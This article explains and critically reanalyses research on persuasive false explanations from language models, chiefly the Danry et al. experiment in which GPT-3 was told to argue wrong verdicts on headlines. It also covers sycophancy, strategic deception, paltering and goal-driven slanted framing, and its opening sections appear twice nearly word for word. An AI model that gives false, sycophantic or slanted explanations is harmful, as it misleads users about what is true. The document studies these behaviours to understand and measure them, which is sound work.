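# Persuasive False Explanations: How Convincing Reasons Raise Belief in Misinformation

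## What a persuasive false explanation is

A persuasive false explanation is a set of reasons that supports a wrong conclusion and makes people more confident in it. People have always produced such explanations, for example in advertising, politics and medicine. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too. A chatbot asked whether something is true usually gives a paragraph of reasons with its answer, and the paragraph can read just as smoothly when the answer is wrong. Psychologists have studied how the mere presence of a reason sways people since the 1970s. Experiments with AI-written reasons are much newer, and their results conflict, mainly on whether explanations help people judge claims or mislead them, and whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones.

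### Claim, verdict, explanation

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented but realistic case. Someone sees the headline "vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis" on social media, doubts it, finds no reporting on it and asks an AI assistant. The assistant says the headline is true because vaccine makers use lyophilization and chromatography, processes that produce carbon monoxide, which makes the climate crisis worse.

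Lyophilization and chromatography are both real processes. Lyophilization is freeze-drying. According to *Challenges of Storage and Stability of mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines*, the manufacturer freezes the vaccine and then removes the water, which makes the product more stable. Chromatography separates a mixture into its components, and manufacturers use it for purification. Danry and colleagues say there is no evidence that either process contributes significantly to greenhouse gas emissions.

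The headline is the *claim*. "This is true" is the *verdict*, a statement that the claim is true or false. Everything after "because" is the *explanation*, the reasons offered for the verdict. To measure what reasons add, a researcher must compare people who saw only a verdict with people who saw the same verdict plus reasons. An explanation gives readers reasons that they can check and that may also convince them, whereas a verdict alone leaves them nothing to examine except the reputation of whoever issued it.

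A *false explanation* is one that supports a wrong verdict, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. It can defend a false claim, as in the vaccine case, or attack a true one. Bad reasons for correct verdicts do not count. For example, someone who rejects the vaccine headline because they believe vaccine factories emit nothing at all has reached the correct verdict from a false belief.

### Mistakes, instructions and intentions

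The assistant's answer about vaccines could have come about in several ways. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar case, in which a chatbot falsely says that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement, and the same analysis applies here. The system may lack the relevant information and complete the text with something plausible. It may have better information but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement (sycophancy). Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false answer serves. The text would be the same in all three cases, so Shi and colleagues distinguish them by the process that produced it. They call it strategic deception only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis.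 *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds another possibility, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which is text produced to influence an audience with no regard for whether it is true.

Experimenters often use the word "deceptive" without implying an intention to deceive. Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive when it presents a true claim as false or a false claim as true. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…". The researchers chose the side and the model supplied the reasons, which doesn't require the model to have any intention. Danry and colleagues liken the results to hallucinations, the confident fabrications that language models produce unprompted. Shi and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, including simple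 errors.

A *deceptive explanation* is a false explanation produced either to mislead or by a system instructed to argue for the wrong verdict. The explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment meet the second condition.

We can probably learn a lot about a chatbot's honest mistakes from experiments on falsehoods it was told to write, since the reader sees only the text. But the samples differ. Danry and colleagues generated five explanations for each side of a headline and kept the ones that ranked highest on relevance and lack of repetition, whereas a chatbot's everyday errors reach readers unfiltered. Those errors may also be concentrated in obscure topics, where readers are least able to check them.

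### How the reasons can go wrong

An explanation consists of premises (the claims it presents as facts) and an inference from them to the verdict. It is *logically valid* if true premises would guarantee a true verdict. Validity concerns only the inference, so a valid explanation can have false premises.

One version of the vaccine argument starts from the premise that vaccine plants emit more greenhouse gas than any other human activity, because freeze-drying and chromatography release so much of it. The second premise is that whatever emits the most is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The conclusion that vaccine production is the leading cause follows from these premises, but the first is wildly false. *The relevance of sustainable laboratory practices* estimates that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies together emit about 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a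 unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale) a year, and vaccine makers are only part of that industry. Climate TRACE's *Independent Greenhouse gas Emissions Tracking* (2026) puts the world total for 2025 at 60.63 billion tonnes, so the whole industry accounts for about a third of one per cent. The two figures come from different methods, and probably different years, but no reasonable correction would close a 300-fold gap.

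The premises can also be true but fail to support the conclusion. *mRNA vaccine in cancer therapy* notes that manufacturers commonly freeze-dry vaccines, which uses more energy than spray drying. *The Ecological Footprint of COVID-19 mRNA Vaccines* reports that the dry ice, freezers, trucks and aircraft that mRNA vaccines need add to their environmental impact. A false explanation could cite these facts and conclude that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. Looking up each fact will confirm it but won't reveal that the argument lacks any comparison with other sources of emissions. Danry and colleagues present their own example as a wrong conclusion drawn from correct information. It seems to me to combine a faulty inference with a false premise, since the carbon monoxide looks invented.

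## What a persuasive false explanation is

A persuasive false explanation is a set of reasons that supports a wrong conclusion and makes people more confident in it. People have always produced such explanations, for example in advertising, politics and medicine. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too. When asked whether something is true, a chatbot usually gives a paragraph of reasons with its answer, which can read just as smoothly when the answer is wrong. Psychologists have studied how the mere presence of a reason sways people since the 1970s. Experiments with AI-written reasons are much newer, and their results conflict, especially on whether explanations help people judge claims or mislead them, and whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones.

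### Claim, verdict, explanation

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) describes an invented but realistic case. Someone on social media sees the headline "vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis", doubts it, finds no reporting on it and asks an AI assistant. The assistant answers that the headline is true because vaccine makers use lyophilization and chromatography, and these processes produce carbon monoxide, which worsens the climate crisis.

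Lyophilization and chromatography are both real processes. Lyophilization is freeze-drying. *Challenges of Storage and Stability of mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines* describes how the manufacturer freezes the vaccine and then removes the water, which makes the product more stable. Chromatography separates a mixture into its components, and manufacturers use it for purification. According to Danry and colleagues, there is no evidence that either process contributes significantly to greenhouse gas emissions.

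The headline is the *claim*. "This is true" is the *verdict*, a statement that the claim is true or false. Everything after "because" is the *explanation*, the reasons for the verdict. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers must compare people who saw only a verdict with people who saw the same verdict plus reasons. Readers who see only a verdict can judge it only by the reputation of whoever issued it, while an explanation gives them reasons they can check but that may also persuade them.

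A *false explanation* is one that supports a wrong verdict, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. It can defend a false claim, as in the vaccine case, or attack a true one. The definition excludes bad reasons for correct verdicts. For example, someone might correctly reject the vaccine headline because they falsely believe that vaccine factories emit nothing at all.

### Mistakes, instructions and intentions

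The assistant's answer about vaccines could have several causes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar case, in which a chatbot falsely says that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it, and the same explanations apply here. The system may lack the relevant information and complete the text with something plausible. It may have better information but agree with the user anyway because its training rewarded agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may have an objective that the false answer serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Because the text would be the same in each case, Shi and colleagues distinguish the cases by the process that produced it. They call it strategic deception only when evidence shows that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its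 output on that basis. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds another possibility, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which is text that aims to influence an audience with no regard for whether it is true.

Experimenters often use the word "deceptive" without implying an intent to deceive. Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive when it presents a true claim as false or a false claim as true. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…", so the researchers chose which side the model argued. This procedure doesn't require the model to have any intention, and Danry and colleagues liken the results to hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up unprompted. Shi and colleagues use the word even more broadly, for any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs,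 including simple errors.

A usage between these two is clearer. A *deceptive explanation* is a false explanation that someone or something produced to mislead, or that a system produced when instructed to argue for the wrong verdict. The explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment qualify because the system that produced them was given such an instruction.

Experiments on falsehoods that a model was told to write probably also reveal a good deal about errors it makes without such instructions, since the reader sees only the text. But Danry and colleagues generated five explanations for each side of a headline and picked from those that ranked highest on relevance and lack of repetition, whereas a chatbot's everyday errors reach readers unfiltered. Those errors may also be more common on obscure topics, where readers are least able to check them.

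### How the reasons can go wrong

An explanation consists of premises (the claims it presents as facts) and an inference from them to the verdict. It is *logically valid* if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of the verdict, so a valid explanation can still have false premises.

One version of the vaccine argument starts from the premise that vaccine plants emit more greenhouse gas than any other human activity, because freeze-drying and chromatography release so much of it. Its second premise is that whatever emits the most is the leading cause of the climate crisis, and it concludes that vaccine production is the leading cause. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. *The relevance of sustainable laboratory practices* estimates that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies together emit about 200 million tonnes a year of carbon dioxide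 equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. Vaccine makers are only part of that industry. Climate TRACE's *Independent Greenhouse gas Emissions Tracking* (2026) puts the world total for 2025 at 60.63 billion tonnes, so the whole industry accounts for about a third of one per cent. The two figures rest on different methods, but no reasonable correction would close a 300-fold gap.

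The premises can also be true but fail to support the conclusion. Manufacturers commonly freeze-dry vaccines, which uses more energy than spray drying, as *mRNA vaccine in cancer therapy* notes. The dry ice, freezers, trucks and aircraft that mRNA vaccines need add to their environmental impact, according to *The Ecological Footprint of COVID-19 mRNA Vaccines*. A false explanation could cite these facts and conclude that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. A reader who looks up each fact will find it confirmed, but checking them one by one will not reveal that the argument lacks any comparison with other sources of emissions. Danry and colleagues present their example as a wrong conclusion from correct information, but the carbon monoxide in it looks invented, so the example seems to have a false premise as well as a faulty inference.

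Plenty of good reasoning is not logically valid. "Climate scientists attribute most warming to fossil fuels, so a headline denying this is almost certainly wrong" is a sensible argument, but the experts' agreement does not guarantee the conclusion. An invalid explanation may therefore be anything from strong evidence to a non sequitur.

A false explanation is harder to catch when it misleads through its selection of facts. *The relevance of sustainable laboratory practices* repeats a figure that the emission intensity of the pharmaceutical industry was 55 per cent above that of the car industry in 2015. Intensity here means emissions per dollar of revenue, so a fairly small industry can have a higher intensity than a large one. A reader who thinks of cars as major polluters, and who sees the 55 per cent without the industry's total, will naturally conclude that drug and vaccine makers are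 worse. This inference does not follow either, but the fact that would expose it is missing from the page. *Machine Bullshit* uses the term paltering for literally true statements that serve to mislead. Shi and colleagues distinguish omission, which withholds relevant facts, from pragmatic distortion, which misleads through framing and emphasis. Of the 50 benchmarks for deception in language models that they surveyed, all tested for fabricated content, but only three touched on pragmatic distortion.

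A newer benchmark suggests that an explanation can be slanted without leaving anything out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 language model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, in each of 160 scenarios. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. With the goal, the models still included nearly all the adverse facts, but they tended to put the favourable ones earlier and use more flattering wording, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. The goal shifted the models' framing scores by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted the balance of included facts by at most 0.03 on a scale of the same length. These scores describe the texts, not what readers came to believe. Still, a slanted defence of the vaccine headline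 could well mention the industry's true share of emissions but place it in a subordinate clause near the end.

### Persuasive, correct, faithful

Researchers who study AI explanations also distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call an explanation plausible if it appears convincing or in line with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's decision process. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) had already warned that the push for more plausible explanations might make them less faithful, and Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, pointed out that convincing but wrong explanations can create unsupported confidence in a model.

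A *faithful explanation* reports what actually led the system to its answer. A correct explanation uses true premises that support a right verdict, and a persuasive one convinces people. An explanation can have any combination of these three properties.

An explanation can be persuasive without being correct or faithful to how the assistant reached its answer. Suppose the assistant endorses the vaccine headline because it has confused emissions per dollar with total emissions, and its explanation gives exactly that comparison. The explanation is false but faithful, and many readers would find it persuasive. If the assistant instead leaned towards "true" because the question's wording suggested that the user already believed the headline, and then gave freeze-drying as the reason, the explanation would be false and unfaithful but just as persuasive. Correct explanations can also be faithful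 or unfaithful. An assistant might reject the headline because it resembles a known hoax in its training data, then cite the 200 million tonnes against the 60 billion. Those reasons are correct and persuasive but played no part in the answer. Reporting the resemblance to a hoax would have been faithful, but it might not have persuaded a sceptical reader.

Someone who only wants to know whether the headline is true needs a correct explanation. Faithfulness offers this reader little protection, since a faithful account of a mistake still supports the mistake. It matters more to the engineer or auditor who has to find out why the system failed. Persuasiveness also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms impress a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. A vaccine engineer would presumably be quick to reject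 the explanation involving carbon monoxide.

### Measuring what an explanation does to a reader

*Belief change* is the difference between a person's rating of a claim before and after the explanation. Danry and colleagues had participants rate each statement from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), then showed them the AI feedback and let them revise the rating. They found that false explanations moved beliefs more than false verdicts without explanations did.

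*Discernment* is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and a simple measure of it is the gap between a person's average ratings of the two. Belief change alone cannot show whether discernment has improved. Suppose a reader rates ten true claims and ten false ones, including the vaccine headline, and then reads an explanation for each. The table shows the starting point and two possible outcomes.

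| | Average rating of true claims | Average rating of false claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| After explanations that raise belief in everything | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| After explanations that help the reader judge | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

In the middle row, belief in true and false claims has risen by one point each, so discernment has not changed. The explanations are still harmful because the reader's average rating of the false claims has crossed the midpoint of the scale, from mild disbelief to mild belief. The middle row also shows no *truth advantage*, the amount by which arguing for a true claim is more persuasive than arguing for a false one. If the explanations had raised belief in the true claims by one point and in the false ones by only 0.6, the truth advantage would be 0.4.

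The direction of the change matters, but for one of their main comparisons Danry and colleagues took the absolute difference between the two ratings, which ignores it. Both outcomes in the table therefore count as a change of one point, although the first leaves the reader believing more falsehoods and the second fewer. It also counts a reader who reacts against an explanation as one whom the explanation moved.

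Studies of AI advice usually record decisions instead of ratings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines *overreliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, so a person can distrust a system and still follow it. Suppose an assistant gives ten right answers and ten wrong ones. Without explanations, a user accepts six of the right answers and four of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts eight of the right answers and six of the wrong ones. Overreliance rises from 40 to 60 per cent and under-reliance falls from 40 to 20 per cent, but the user judges 12 of the 20 answers correctly in both cases.

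Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, conclude that explanations had roughly this effect in their experiment, and call them "persuasive but not informative". Participants judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. The results were more favourable to explanations than that phrase suggests. Participants who saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75 per cent of the right answers, compared with 61 per cent among those who saw no explanation. Acceptance of wrong answers rose less, from roughly 54 to 58 per cent (calculated from the published rates), and overall accuracy rose from 53.8 to 58.3 per cent. With only 25 people in each condition, chance could account for differences of this size. The study measures "false trust" as the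 share of accepted answers that were wrong. This fell from 47.3 to 43.9 per cent because acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones.

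## What a false explanation adds to a false verdict

The experiment by Danry and colleagues tests most directly what reasons add to a wrong verdict. Some participants saw only an AI system's verdict on whether a headline was true or false, while others also read its reasons. The same headlines appeared with right and wrong verdicts, so the experiment also measures what reasons add to a right one. However, the published coefficients are easy to misread, and the paper's tables do not fully support several of its conclusions.

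### How the experiment worked

The headlines were mostly about American politics and the war in Ukraine, such as the true "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland" and the false "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO". To show GPT-3 what a fact-check looks like, the researchers gave it 12 examples from a public collection of short statements, with the reasons journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave for their verdicts. They then checked the facts and logic of GPT-3's explanations for 40 headlines and kept 28 headlines, each with one explanation for the right verdict and one for the wrong verdict, which they call honest and deceptive explanations. The two sets did not differ detectably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

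Each participant rated 20 headlines on the scale from 1 to 5, saw the AI feedback after each rating and could then revise it. The slider started at their previous answer, so people who left it alone were counted as not changing their minds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see either verdicts alone or verdicts with explanations. About half of the verdicts each person saw were wrong, and nobody knew which. For the Poland headline, people who got the wrong verdict read that the headline was false. Those in the explanation group also read that Biden had never visited troops in Poland, only troops in Germany who might go there.

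The number of participants differs between versions of the study because only the earlier version includes a second group, who judged trivia. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, reports 589 people who rated headlines and 610 who rated trivia statements. The total is 1,199, but the abstract gives 1,192, the number who passed an attention check. The version presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, focuses on the 589 people who rated headlines. Of these, 289 saw bare verdicts and 300 saw explanations. Each person gave 20 ratings, for a total of 11,780 observations behind the main results.

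### What the coefficients mean

Danry and colleagues analysed the final ratings with a regression, a statistical model that calculates each group's average by adding adjustments, called coefficients, to a starting value. They report that wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72, and that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. All four coefficients are statistically significant, but only the 0.71 is a difference between two groups' average ratings.

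The regression table shows what each number compares. Its starting value, 1.68, is the average rating of a false headline after a *right* verdict without an explanation. The comparison group therefore had feedback, and the feedback was correct. Adding up the coefficients gives the average for every combination:

| | Right verdict only | Right verdict and explanation | Wrong verdict only | Wrong verdict and explanation |
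|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| Discernment (true minus false) | 1.94 | 2.16 | 0.22 | −0.28 |

The paper reports that a wrong verdict alone left belief in false headlines 0.71 points higher, and belief in true headlines 1.01 points lower, than a right verdict did. Together, these shifts make up the total 1.72-point loss of discernment.

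Adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 (from 2.39 to 2.64) and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount (from 2.61 to 2.36). The published 0.32 is larger because it also includes the 0.07 by which honest explanations lowered belief in false headlines. Similarly, the −0.72 is the difference between two changes in discernment: −0.50 when explanations accompanied wrong verdicts and +0.22 when they accompanied right ones.

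An extra 0.25 on a four-point range is a modest effect. Most of the total difference between a bare right verdict and a wrong verdict with reasons comes from the verdict itself, about three quarters on false headlines and four fifths on true ones. After reading a deceptive explanation, participants rated false headlines 2.64 on average, which is below the midpoint of 3, so they still leaned towards thinking them false. But the explanations did affect discernment. People who saw only wrong verdicts still rated true headlines slightly above false ones, whereas people who also saw reasons rated the false headlines higher.

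The same figures suggest that whether explanations help or harm overall depends on how often the AI system is right. Honest explanations improved discernment by 0.22 and deceptive ones reduced it by 0.50, so the effects would cancel out if the system were right about 69 per cent of the time. In the experiment, where half the verdicts were wrong, explanations did slightly more harm than good. Explanations from a system that was right 90 per cent of the time would improve discernment on average if the effects stayed the same size. They might not, because people who see few errors may become less careful about the remaining ones.

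Every group in the experiment received some feedback, but participants' first ratings can serve as a baseline. Danry and colleagues report that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after deceptive explanations than before any feedback. They support this with the coefficients 1.03 and −2.44, but those compare deceptive explanations with honest ones, so they don't measure how much a false explanation changes the judgment of someone who has heard nothing from an AI system.

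### The trivia result

The 610 people in the other half of the preprint's experiment followed the same procedure with statements from a quiz list, such as "The Empire State building has more than 70 elevators". The AI system's wrong one-word verdicts misled people even more here than on headlines. False statements had an average rating of 2.29 after a right verdict and 3.48 after a wrong one, while true statements averaged 3.81 after a right verdict and 2.43 after a wrong one. After wrong verdicts, then, people rated the false statements about one point higher than the true ones.

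For trivia, deceptive explanations had no detectable effect beyond that of a bare wrong verdict. With an explanation, false statements averaged 3.47, almost the same as with the verdict alone, and true statements averaged 2.25, which is 0.18 lower. The coefficient that was 0.32 for headlines was 0.01 for trivia, and the one that was −0.72 for headlines was −0.28 for trivia, which is not statistically significant. The CHI paper reports these numbers in its tables beside the results for headlines but does not discuss them, although they are directly relevant to how far its conclusion extends.

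The trivia result doesn't rule out an effect of explanations on this sort of statement. The coefficient of 0.01 has a standard error (its uncertainty from sampling) of 0.15, so the data are compatible with any value from about −0.28 to 0.30. For headlines, the corresponding range is about 0.08 to 0.56. If explanations had the same effect in both domains, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten. Explanations may matter more for headlines, or they may have the same small effect in both domains, with one estimate falling below it and the other above it by chance.

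Danry and colleagues suggest that people accept verdicts on trivia more readily because little is at stake, whereas news matters to them personally, so their minds are harder to change. Ignorance could have the same effect. Someone with no idea how many lifts the Empire State Building has can't check the verdict against anything they know, so the verdict alone may persuade them, leaving the explanation nothing to add. People already have beliefs that bear on a headline about Biden or Putin, and an explanation can give them a reason to set those beliefs aside. Participants did report knowing less about the false trivia than about the false headlines (2.25 against 2.71 on a five-point scale), but they reported equal knowledge of true trivia and true headlines.

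The trivia explanations were also poor. One put the moon's width at 2,159,000 kilometres as evidence that Australia is not wider than the moon. Another cited the jack's moustache as a reason to reject a statement about the moustaches on playing-card kings. Reasons like these may add little to a bare verdict.

The preprint also mislabels two trivia items. Its table of examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, so the correct explanation, that flight recorders are bright orange, appears as deceptive. The full list of materials codes this item correctly, so the mistake is probably confined to the table. The full list does mislabel another item. It gives "Bugatti cars are made in Italy" as false, but labels the verdict "FALSE" deceptive and the verdict "TRUE" honest. If the analysis used those labels, it counted people who received the right verdict as deceived. An error in one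 of 28 items could change the averages only slightly, and could not explain why explanations made so little difference.

### Are false explanations more persuasive than correct ones?

The claim in the CHI paper's title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones, comes from a separate analysis. Danry and colleagues measured how far each person's rating moved, in either direction, after an explanation. Honest explanations moved ratings of false headlines by 0.39 points on average, and deceptive ones moved them by 0.68. For true headlines, the figures were 0.54 and 0.94. Both differences are statistically significant, but the researchers had not preregistered the comparison, meaning they had not committed to it before seeing the data.

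This comparison favours deceptive explanations because people usually begin with some idea of what is true. Someone who rates a true headline 3.8 can move up by at most 1.2 points after an honest explanation but down by as much as 2.8 after a deceptive one. Even if the scale had no limits, an honest explanation should often change belief only slightly, because it tells a reader who already doubts a false headline that the doubt is justified.

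The published tables do not give the average first ratings, but they can be reconstructed. False headlines averaged 1.61 after honest explanations and 2.64 after deceptive ones. If nearly everyone who changed their rating moved it in the direction of the explanation, undoing the average changes gives starting points of 2.00 and 1.96. The same calculation for true headlines gives 3.23 and 3.30. The two figures in each pair are close, which suggests that the assumption is about right and that people started near 2.0 on false headlines and 3.3 on true ones.

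A rating of 2.0 can fall by only one point but rise by three. On false headlines, honest explanations therefore moved people about 40 per cent of the way to the bottom of the scale, while deceptive ones moved them about 23 per cent of the way to the top. Honest explanations were more effective by this measure. On true headlines, honest explanations covered 31 per cent of the available distance and deceptive ones 41 per cent, so deceptive explanations kept a smaller advantage. Share of the available distance may not be the right measure of persuasion either, since moving someone from doubt to near certainty may be harder than moving them towards the middle. But because the ranking for false headlines reverses under another reasonable measure, it is not strong evidence that false reasons are inherently more persuasive.

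Bare verdicts show a similar imbalance. Because participants were randomly assigned, those who saw no explanations should have had about the same first ratings as those who did. If so, their ratings of true headlines moved roughly 0.35 points after a right verdict and 0.65 after a wrong one. This 0.30 difference arose without explanations, yet it is most of the 0.40 that the paper attributes to deceptive ones. On false headlines, the difference between bare verdicts was smaller, about 0.1 out of the 0.29. Explanations did seem to contribute something here, but honest ones could not lower the average much further, because a bare right verdict had already brought it down to 1.68.

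The team's own pilot study found no overall advantage for deceptive explanations. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, had 128 people judge 14 headlines before and after reading GPT-3's explanations, and scored the judgments for accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent. On true headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy from 53 to 84 per cent, while deceptive ones lowered it to 42. On false headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy from 63 to 79 per cent, while deceptive ones lowered it to 26. Averaged over both kinds of headline, each type of explanation moved accuracy by about 24 percentage points. These are net changes, in which opposite movements cancel out, so they are not exactly comparable with the later measure. Still, deceptive explanations moved people less than honest ones on true headlines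 in the pilot and more in the larger experiment, which suggests that the ranking depends on the particular headlines and explanations.

In the preprint's list of materials, 15 of the 28 honest headline explanations are labeled "invalid". One explanation for rejecting the headline that Anthony Fauci won the Nobel Peace Prize is that Barack Obama won it in 2009. Another, given in support of a headline about whether a deal with Iran would involve American taxpayers' money, describes limits on uranium enrichment. Deceptive explanations were invalid about as often, so the comparison between the two sets of GPT-3 text is fair, but it doesn't show how a deceptive explanation would fare against a good fact-check.

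A better test would start with undecided people, who can move in either direction. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) took this approach in conversations about conspiracy theories, using newer models. On average, arguing against the theories did not consistently change belief more than arguing for them, although it produced more of the very large changes. This result does not support a general advantage for false arguments, but it also gives little reason to expect them to be much weaker.

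### Does it matter whether the explanation is logical?

Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when they were logically invalid (coefficient −0.35, *p* = 0.02). They found no significant effect of validity for true headlines. They conclude from this that training in logic could protect people. In the discussion, they also say that invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines did not affect people at all.

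The −0.35 is again an adjustment to other coefficients. Adding up the terms in the validity table gives false headlines an average rating of 2.58 with valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 with invalid ones, a simple difference of 0.23. For true headlines, the corresponding averages are 2.48 and 2.46.

A more serious problem is that the validity analysis seems to have included people who saw only verdicts, with their ratings labelled according to explanations they never read. The paper says it used only the 6,000 ratings from people who saw explanations, but the table lists all 11,780 observations. The averages support the table. False headlines with deceptive explanations averaged 2.64 in the main analysis, but a group made up of one part averaging 2.58 and another averaging 2.35 cannot average 2.64. If those people were included, part of the apparent effect of validity comes from people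 whom validity could not have influenced.

The headlines themselves could also have influenced readers. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so comparing valid and invalid explanations also means comparing different headlines. Of the 11 false headlines, four had valid deceptive explanations, including one about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and then delete it. The other seven had invalid ones, including headlines about Dick Cheney's execution at Guantánamo Bay and the Obamas' divorce after Barack Obama came out as gay. Readers may well find the execution of a former vice-president harder to believe than an offer from Musk, whatever the explanation. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to give the same headline a valid explanation for some readers and an invalid one for others.

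The labels are also less strict than the definition of validity implies. The valid explanation for the Musk headline says that he has offered to buy Facebook but does not mention deleting it. The explanation for a headline saying that Biden has no nuclear launch codes is labeled "invalid", even though it says he has no access to the procedures for ordering a strike, which comes fairly close to establishing the claim. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary on the researchers' site, describes invalid explanations as "unrelated to the news title". Participants may have been responding to relevance, which is easier to notice than a gap in an argument.

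An exploratory analysis in the preprint points in a similar direction. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 divide each explanation into claims and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the public would be to see each claim as supporting the verdict. On false headlines, explanations with higher scores raised belief more, by 1.26 points across the full range of scores. The reported figure for true headlines is −1.36, but this too is an adjustment and must be added to the 1.26. The result is −0.10, so perceived support made almost no difference on true headlines. GPT-4's estimate of how true the claims would seem had no significant effect on belief in either kind of headline.

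These are a language model's guesses about what people would think, and for false headlines they cover only 11 explanations. Any other difference among those 11 texts could have produced the pattern. The analysis of length is even less certain, because the coefficient has opposite signs in the text and the table. The text gives +0.03 per word for true headlines, which is the basis for its inference that long deceptive explanations can backfire. The table gives −0.03, which would mean that longer ones did more damage.

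### Who was affected?

Participants answered three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Earlier research had found that people who do well on the test are better at recognising misinformation, but Danry and colleagues found no significant evidence that high scores protected people from wrong verdicts or deceptive explanations. When the coefficients are added up, a difference of one standard deviation in test scores corresponds to a difference of at most about 0.05 in ratings after a deceptive explanation.

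The authors suggest that an AI system presented as a fact-checker may override people's tendency to reflect. But they measured that tendency with three questions, a rough measure that makes any real relationship look weaker. On true headlines, the estimate of how much reflection changed the effect of explanations was −0.25, with a standard error of 0.17, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable relationship.

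Bare verdicts had a clearly larger effect on people who trusted AI more. According to the regression table, a person one standard deviation above average in trust rated false headlines about 0.32 points higher than an average person after a wrong verdict. The table gives coefficients of 0.35 and −0.58 for trust, while the text gives 0.38 and −0.64, but the pattern is the same. Trust did not detectably change how much explanations added. A sceptical user therefore resists a bare "TRUE" better than a trusting one does, but seems no better at resisting an added explanation. Participants answered the trust questions only after finishing the headlines, so those who found the feedback convincing may have reported more trust as a result.

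The CHI paper reports that participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines (0.18, *p* = 0.02). MIT Media Lab calls them "paradoxically, more influenced". They did not end up believing more falsehoods than everyone else, but they lost most of the small advantage they otherwise had. Under the other three kinds of feedback, people who rated their knowledge higher believed false headlines less, by 0.11 to 0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. With deceptive explanations, this difference shrank to 0.05.

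If the result is reliable, losing an advantage is still a real effect. An explanation may be especially persuasive to people who know enough to follow it but not enough to see what is wrong with it. But this was one of many tests, so a *p*-value of 0.02 is fairly weak evidence. Participants also rated their own knowledge after seeing the AI feedback. Reading several confident sentences about an unfamiliar subject could have made them feel they knew more about it, and this feeling may have been strongest in those the explanation persuaded. The trivia data showed no such pattern.

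### Other experiments

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues released the raw ratings, materials and analysis code in *deceptive-ai* in July 2023. Anyone can check the first ratings reconstructed above, or rerun the validity analysis on the people who saw explanations. There seems to be no published reanalysis that does either, and no direct replication with a newer model. The nearest comparisons come from experiments that share part of the design.

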